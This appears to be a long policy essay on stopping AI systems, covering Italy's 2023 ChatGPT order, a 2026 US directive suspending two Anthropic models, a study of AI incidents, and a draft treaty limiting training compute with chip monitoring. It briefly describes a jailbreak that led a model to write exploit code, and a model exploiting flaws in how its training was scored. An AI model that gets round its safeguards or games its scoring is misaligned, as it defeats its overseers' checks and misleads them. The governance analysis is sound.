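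The White House must review the 2026 prohibition at least every four years, but the policy sets no condition that, once met, would restore researchers' funding. Such a rule makes sense if the experiments are never worth the risk, which is the policy's stated position. It gives scientists who disagree little reason to help improve the policy.

### Should AI researchers follow the 1974 example?

AI researchers had already invited the comparison in 2017, when a group met at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles for beneficial AI, which the Future of Life Institute later cited in its open letter. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* excerpts a 2023 article whose author asked whether AI researchers should now do what Berg had done. The author thought building a mind was much harder than AI developers assumed, but welcomed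 the caution even if it was excessive. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the lesson that oversight and innovation can go together.

The history supports that lesson for a short, narrow pause. Deferring two types of experiment slowed genetic engineering only briefly, and Berg later thought the early caution might have helped the field succeed. The caution also calmed public fears.

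But NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for nearly all the work. Companies pay for most frontier AI training themselves, so no agency can stop a run by withholding a grant. A government could refuse to buy from a company that ignored a pause, but a company with enough private customers could afford to lose the contracts. Stopping such a company would take a law, and American biosecurity policy shows how hard that can be. The advisory board's working group urged oversight of privately funded gain-of-function research in 2016, and ten years later, even after COVID-19, the government was still exploring how to do it.

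Publication also would not expose cheating on an AI moratorium the way it would in biology. A biologist needs to publish a result to get credit for it, while an AI company can use an unannounced model to write its code or speed up its research.

Containment is also harder to apply to AI. NIH could assign a containment level to each kind of experiment in advance, but AI developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. Locked rooms and strict network controls might roughly match P4 physical containment. However, a stolen copy of a model runs just as well on someone else's chips, whereas an EK2 bacterium was very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

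## Orders by which governments have stopped AI models

Governments have already made companies switch off AI models. Italy did this with ChatGPT in March 2023, and the United States did it with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Both governments used laws written for other purposes and acted after the companies had trained and released the models.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from press reports and opened an investigation. Its president issued an urgent order on 30 March, and the full board ratified it on 8 April.

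The president of the Italian data protection authority used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four faults the authority found. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check its users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and covered the data of people in Italy. OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users.

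These complaints had little to do with the dangers described in the open letter. The Garante could act ten days after the bug because it already had the power to regulate how companies handle personal data, and ChatGPT used a great deal of it.

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the authority, and they talked by video two days later. On 11 April the authority agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had met seven conditions, and it set two more to be met later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives the deadlines.

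| Deadline | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | Publish a notice about its use of personal data in training and show it to users; let people object to that use, and correct or delete false information about themselves; change its legal basis for training on users' data; ask users their age |
| 15 May 2023 | Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the authority |
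| 31 May 2023 | Submit a plan for verifying users' ages |
| 30 September 2023 | Start carrying out that plan |

On 28 April OpenAI told the authority that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, 29 days after the order. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the authority gave the new rights and information OpenAI had agreed to provide as the reason for its decision.

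The authority was fairly lenient. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and offered those people a form and an email address in the meantime. The new age check relied on the information users typed in.

The condition about training was also mild. The authority told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to rely instead on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that doesn't require asking them. OpenAI chose legitimate interest. It did not have to delete or retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

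### The fine and the court

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It held, among other things, that OpenAI had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had never reported the March 2023 breach to the authority. It also held that OpenAI had not run an earlier campaign, due in May 2023. OpenAI had placed newspaper notices and arranged a press interview, but had not agreed their content with the authority.

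The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, it annulled the decision because the Italian authority was the wrong one to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, so the judge held that Italy should have handed the case to Ireland at that point. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

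The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. *Establish, Then Escape?* finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and argues that it leaves a gap in enforcement around a product's launch. A company could release a product and then open an office in another EU country, which would take the case away from the authority already investigating it.

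The judgment did not affect the 2023 emergency order. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when it thinks people's rights need urgent protection. Italy could therefore still stop a chatbot quickly, but its attempt to impose a lasting penalty failed after three years.

The authority used its emergency power again in early 2025, when it restricted two Chinese companies from processing Italian users' data through the chatbot DeepSeek, according to Garante Privacy (2026). DeepSeek had gained millions of downloads within days. Its developer had published the model's weights, so anyone in Italy with enough computing power could still run a copy. Such an order is much more effective against a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

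### The American directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and used smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.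 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to the headline of an Axios story cited in Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026).

Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including the Americans the directive did not cover. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

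The shutdown was therefore worldwide partly because of how Anthropic happened to run its accounts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A developer with such checks could obey another directive of this kind and keep serving Americans.

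Anthropic complied but objected the same day. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

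The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that all eight of the other models it tested could also write such code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the directive did not cover.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and the government has not published its own findings. If the company's tests were sound, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model. But officials who learn of a possible bypass may not know for days how serious it is. That is a reasonable argument for suspending the model before testing it, though the argument weakens with each week the suspension lasts.

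This order lasted 19 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government more early access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

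### OpenAI's delay and the limits of Executive Order 14409

In the same month, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, writes that OpenAI complied under protest. The Guardian reported the wider release on 9 July.

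The government's own AI policy did not require either company to get approval for a release. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the directive. It told agencies to develop classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes a pause on AI development, notes that supporters of a market-led approach were pleased that the scheme was voluntary and that the review period had been cut from 90 days.

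The directive therefore needed another legal basis. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, so the government kept whatever powers older laws gave it. The remaining option was export-control law, which governs who may receive a technology. The government has not published the directive, and Anthropic reports only that it cited "national security authorities". Nobody outside the government and the company has seen the reasoning, so it is unclear whether those older laws allow officials to withdraw a commercial chatbot from foreign users.

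OpenAI's delay had an even weaker basis. Perez traces it to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, took over those agreements. OpenAI could in principle have refused. But by 26 June, when the Guardian reported that OpenAI was staggering the release, Anthropic's best models had been offline for two weeks, so OpenAI could see what might happen to a company that released a model the government was worried about.

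The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary system had become a licensing scheme whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this reading some support when he said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would explicitly authorize the government to block models.

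Italy explained its order better than the Commerce Department did. The Garante named the legal articles it thought OpenAI had broken, published its conditions with dates, and told the company how to appeal. Another chatbot company could read the order and fix the same problems before the Garante acted against it. A developer that wanted to avoid what happened to Anthropic had to guess what would worry the Commerce Department.

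### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out whether stops like these are rare, Perez used the 1,480 entries in the AI Incident Database as of May 2026. The database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. He set aside 80 entries to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400.

The models first labeled each incident by whether AI was central to the harm. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand, and judged the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

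In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order by a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

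Public authorities stopped 99 systems, about 8% of the total. Some of these cases are very different from a halt on a chatbot, such as the American order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

Perez also examined the 972 incidents in which no one stopped the system. In 340 of them, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, the means to do so were absent. He attributes 506 of these to a lack of legal or institutional authority, although the technology was available. In 30 of the 35 such cases involving AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision), however, the technology was lacking. Giving regulators more power would therefore help least with AI agents, the systems that most worry supporters of an AI halt.

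The 80% figure needs some care because the database collects things that went wrong, so a harm that someone quietly prevented is less likely to appear in it. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. For example, he classed a fatal Tesla crash as an incident without a stop, although there was hardly time for anyone to intervene. The two models' answers on what had stopped a system matched in about 80% of cases, but their answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the models' answers had matched, he changed five.

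The finding about missing legal authority is the weakest. Perez had no measure of how often the models agreed on it, and his rules automatically counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. He acknowledges that someone who thinks it is technically impossible to screen such content reliably would classify many of those cases differently.

The study also provides little evidence about moratoria meant to prevent harm, because a database of incidents would not normally include a training run that has not yet hurt anyone, even if a government should have stopped it.

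### Which AI laws contain a power to stop

Perez then examined 40 AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement on stopping, whether a government power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the means of stopping. They are the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. Perez says his list is probably not exhaustive.

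Most of these requirements are narrow. California's requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence to use an AI system if the customer has disabled the system's labelling. The Chinese rules mainly let regulators suspend a service. Vietnam's law goes further and lets state agencies require that a system be suspended or recalled after a serious incident.

Only one binding provision covers the general-purpose models that chatbots and agents run on. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is stronger than any Italy had in 2023, and it comes from a law about AI. But it applies to making a model available, so the Commission could not use it to stop a company from training one.

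The count probably understates what governments can do, because the laws behind the two main orders in this section, the GDPR and American export controls, are not among the 40. Consumer protection law is also missing. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission used it to make the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

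### Why the orders did not reach training

Italy and the United States showed that a government can take a named model off the market within hours. Both acted on narrow grounds, Italy on a privacy complaint and the United States on a reported jailbreak, and both relented within a month. Neither government halted any training. The American directive allowed Anthropic to train its next model, although foreign staff could no longer use the company's two newest models in their work.

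These orders were easy to enforce for several reasons that would not apply to a halt on training. Any customer could check whether Fable 5 was offline by trying to use it. Each company had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted its product back. Anthropic could also keep selling its other models while it waited. A developer told to stop training for years would have much more to gain from a lawsuit.

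These legal grounds would also be harder to apply to training. Export controls give officials little power over an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff. Privacy law applies more readily, because developers train on personal data. But when the Garante found that OpenAI had no legal basis for using it, the regulator let the company choose another basis and continue.

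California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the finished model and the copies under their control. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

So far, companies have interrupted training only by their own choice. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back part of the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. In April, Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement learning environments. It disclosed neither interruption until August, according to Perez, and customers could not have noticed either one from the products they used.

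## A proposed treaty to halt large training runs

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the statement.

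A month later, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to implement such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft has fifteen articles and is the most detailed design for a halt on training. They describe its numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

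### The United States and China would go first

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else was free to continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would therefore start with the United States and China, which would then try to bring in every other country.

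The two governments would form an Executive Council, which could admit more members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules, and either government could veto its decisions.

Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could keep buying AI chips while non-members generally could not. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its participation. The draft would copy an existing arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

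The United States and China would each be unlikely to sign the treaty without a veto, but the vetoes would make it hard to change. The head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote.

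The consensus rule also weakens inspections. The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Read literally, this rule lets the United States or China block any inspection of its own territory. William Foster raised the same problem with Soviet negotiators in 1963.

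### What the compute thresholds forbid

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run in advance and gives access to all code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing; the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
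| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. It could also pause an approved run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is the lowest of the four that *How to Catch a GPU* compares. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much compute, and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be to become dangerous, and because improving methods will make a run of that size more productive by the time any treaty takes effect.

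By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The draft lets people keep using them, and a separate cap on further training is meant to prevent anyone from making them much more capable. Customers would avoid most of the immediate loss, since a company that relied on an AI system for its accounts could keep using it. Investors who had paid for data centres because they expected better models would lose much more.

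### Registering and moving the chips

The draft requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, because a limit on training can't be enforced if nobody knows where the chips are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that much computing power.

Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the thresholds, using optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips would run. They propose registering the largest clusters first.

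| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Register by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft treaty requires continuous on-site monitoring. Occasional visits would not be enough, because the operator of a large data centre could violate the treaty in an afternoon.

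Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and add cameras, seals and inspectors. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips into a monitored building, but would keep ownership and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft's deadlines need to be reconciled, because one article requires all of this within 120 days, while the appendix gives the smallest clusters two years.

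Monitors would also track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, which would limit the compute overhang that could build up during a long halt.

### Restrictions on research

A cap on compute would not stop AI from improving because, according to the estimate the draft uses, the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues admit restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it here.

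The restrictions would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run across many sites, and improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which work governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

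In the United States, this would probably raise a bigger constitutional problem than the cap on training. The closest precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government went to court under that law to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the law.

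To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This may be manageable, because the draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers in total. But a few people with ordinary computers might find a completely different way to build AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would be much harder to detect.

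*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a more intrusive method, in which software would screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems for signs of restricted research. Such a check may be necessary because interviews with human researchers reveal little about work done by AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now outdated, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

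### Penalties, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A country accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or try to overthrow the government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This is essentially Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes, with rules to keep countries from using it as an excuse for an ordinary war.

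The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and had agreed on methods for superintelligence, and once misuse was under strong controls. They think this could take decades, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Since amendments need consensus, either founding country could keep the halt in place indefinitely, as a minority has done with the whaling moratorium.

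A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but before leaving it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this, because a government that wanted to leave so it could build more powerful AI would have to give up the hardware it needed.

### How inspectors would check for training

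Inside a registered data centre, the main task is to tell training from inference. With 2025 methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one. Operators could therefore connect the chips with slower cables that allow inference but make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. Operators would log their jobs, and inspectors would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched.

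If these checks left too much doubt, the operator would have to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. That would be reliable, but it would also end the permitted use of existing models on those chips. Allowing that use is a large part of the draft's political appeal.

Some of these methods are already in use at nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established, video inspection as relatively established, and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. It suggests that governments could try out such methods when enforcing export controls before relying on them for a treaty.

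Monitoring built into the chips is much less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained "do not yet exist at governance grade". The draft relies on an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the treaty would need on-site inspectors.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
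|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Who bought chips | In use |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Established at nuclear sites |
| Measuring traffic, rerunning jobs | Whether chips are training a model | Prototypes |
| Monitoring built into chips | What each chip is doing, without a visit | Not ready |

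Finding chips that a government has not declared is even harder. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, though that threshold comes from a single analysis and assumes nobody is hiding them. Below that size, data centres quickly become hard to tell from other buildings.

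A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the treaty's limit in 12 days. But at the same speed, it would need about 16 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, and a cluster of 10,000 would need about 19 months. So at first, small hidden clusters would break the rule without training models that rival the most advanced ones. They would become more dangerous as training methods improved, which is one reason the treaty's restrictions on research are so important.

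### When cheating stops paying

No inspection system will catch everything, so the treaty also depends on whether a government thinks cheating is worth the risk. Let G be what it gains from a secret training run that nobody discovers. Let L be how much worse off it is if caught than if it had got away with it, and let p be the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

p × L > G

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the chance of detection has to exceed 10/40, or 25%. If the loss is only 12, it has to exceed 83%. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter anyone.

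*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if it is caught, because its rival then resumes training too. Cheating undetected gains a country 0.7 over complying, but being caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than if it had gone undetected, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%. The payoffs are invented, but they show that inspections can deter cheating without being near-perfect.

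However, 32% is a low standard for a treaty meant to prevent extinction. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it overestimated the gain, would succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors also have to catch a cheating country in time. Gan assumes that a country six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed. But if chips keep accumulating during the pause, then after two years the country would need less than six months to catch up. Inspectors would have to work about twice as fast, which costs more. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling that cost means the two countries can't sustain a pause at all.

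These dates are only as reliable as their assumptions, one of which is that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. The draft treaty would slow that growth by capping chip production and restricting research on better chips. Even so, monitoring would have to become much cheaper over the life of a treaty meant to last decades.

Governments would also have to believe that breaking the treaty would bring the threatened loss. Sanctions could hurt a small country that depends on imported chips, but might not deter a great power that expected a decisive military advantage. A threat to bomb an American or Chinese data centre would be hard to believe, since both countries have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention less violent options that they left out of the draft treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips,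 or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them if either side withdrew.

The most credible penalty for cheating is probably the one in Gan's model, where the other country resumes training. This requires no attack, and a country that has just caught its rival cheating would want to resume anyway. But it would need to have chips and staff ready. In 1961 the United States took more than half a year to resume large atmospheric nuclear tests, and AI researchers would be even less prepared if a treaty had banned their work for ten years.

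The response would also have to come before the cheater finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a country hit by a nuclear first strike may still be able to retaliate, whereas a country that lost the race to human-level AI might have no way to respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more optimistic case that threats could slow AI development, but argues that they probably could not stop it permanently, because better methods and hardware will eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

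Governments could also reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable if breaking it barely improves a country's chance of winning the race and keeping it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues believe that building superintelligence with current methods would probably kill whoever did it. A government that agreed would see no gain in cheating and would need little deterrence. The treaty's inspectors and penalties are needed mainly for governments that think they could control a superintelligence.

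### How far a US–China agreement would reach

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. An agreement between the two would therefore cover roughly 85% from the start. The rest would still be enough for large training runs, so the treaty would have to expand, but the founders would be in a strong position to press other countries to join.

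China's largest sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts a major data centre in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Another building should raise that to 104,000 in late December, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI followed the construction in satellite images and used details such as movement in the cooling fans to judge when each building had started operating. A treaty would need this kind of site-by-site monitoring, and outsiders did it without China's permission.

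Based on Epoch AI's figures for both sites, the chips at Horinger also use more than twice as much power as those at Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. That should make large Chinese clusters somewhat easier to find.

The compute gap also gives an agreement more time to work. In Gan's model, if the lagging country had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in supplies of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Nvidia's chips should meanwhile extend their lead in computing per gigabyte of memory, so China will not necessarily catch up overall. But China will depend less on foreign suppliers, which will weaken the threat of cutting off its chips.

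It is less clear whether the gap makes China more willing to sign. A halt would stop American companies from getting further ahead, but they would keep the best existing models and most of the chips. The Soviet Union rejected a similar bargain in 1946. American officials would have to give up a lead they have spent years protecting with export controls.

### Which developments would end the option for good

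In August 2026, Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, identified 15 developments that could make such a halt impossible. He judged how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and spread without human help |
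| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

Barnett thinks the obstacles that sceptics usually stress, such as governments' refusal to accept inspections, could be reversed. A frightened government can change its mind within weeks, but it can't make researchers forget a more efficient training method or prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. If he is right, waiting for political support before preparing could leave governments willing to stop AI but unable to do it.

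Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly enough to include one that could greatly speed up AI research. Once such a model exists, governments have to monitor inference as well as training. This is a serious problem for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which leaves existing models in use. Allowing this looked fairly safe when they wrote the draft, but it gets riskier with every model released before a treaty takes effect.

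Nobody can say exactly when it would be too late, and Barnett takes this as a reason to act early. A weakness of this argument is that it would have justified acting early at almost any time. It is more convincing for modest measures than for a full halt. Barnett recommends several that governments could take without stopping any training runs, including tracking chips, preventing the spread of chip-making equipment, developing better monitoring, and having the United States and China share information about their data centres.

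### The case against the treaty

The Internet Governance Project, a research group co-founded by Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, argues that no global pause can work. It says every government and computing company would have to take part, and some do not want to. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union do not trust each other enough to stop, and would not want rivals inspecting their most advanced technology. Each would have a strong reason to cheat because it would expect military and commercial benefits from leading in AI.

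The group argues that even perfect inspections would not solve this, because nobody can force a sufficiently powerful government to comply. It also thinks getting rival states to commit to an agreement is harder than designing one, a lesson it learned when it tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. A successful pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. The group also fears that governments would use national security to justify more power over citizens, as the United States did when it tried for decades to restrict civilian encryption.

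Scher and colleagues address distrust fairly well. They assume that the United States and China will suspect each other, so under their treaty each would keep its own intelligence effort and have inspectors at the other's data centres. Barnett adds that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But AI inspectors would have to examine the most valuable commercial technology in either country, which missile inspectors did not, and the draft treaty's rule on challenge inspections would let either side refuse access to the most suspicious sites.

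They also don't need every government to agree at once. Two countries that control most of the world's AI compute could put heavy pressure on everyone else, so the group's first condition is too strict.

Scher and colleagues' reply on enforcement is weaker. They think leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act, by force if necessary. That might work against a small country. Against the United States or China, enforcement would depend on the threat of resuming the race. This threat could deter cheating for a while, but carrying it out would end the halt. The Internet Governance Project is largely right on this point, because a treaty between great powers will last only as long as both prefer it to racing.

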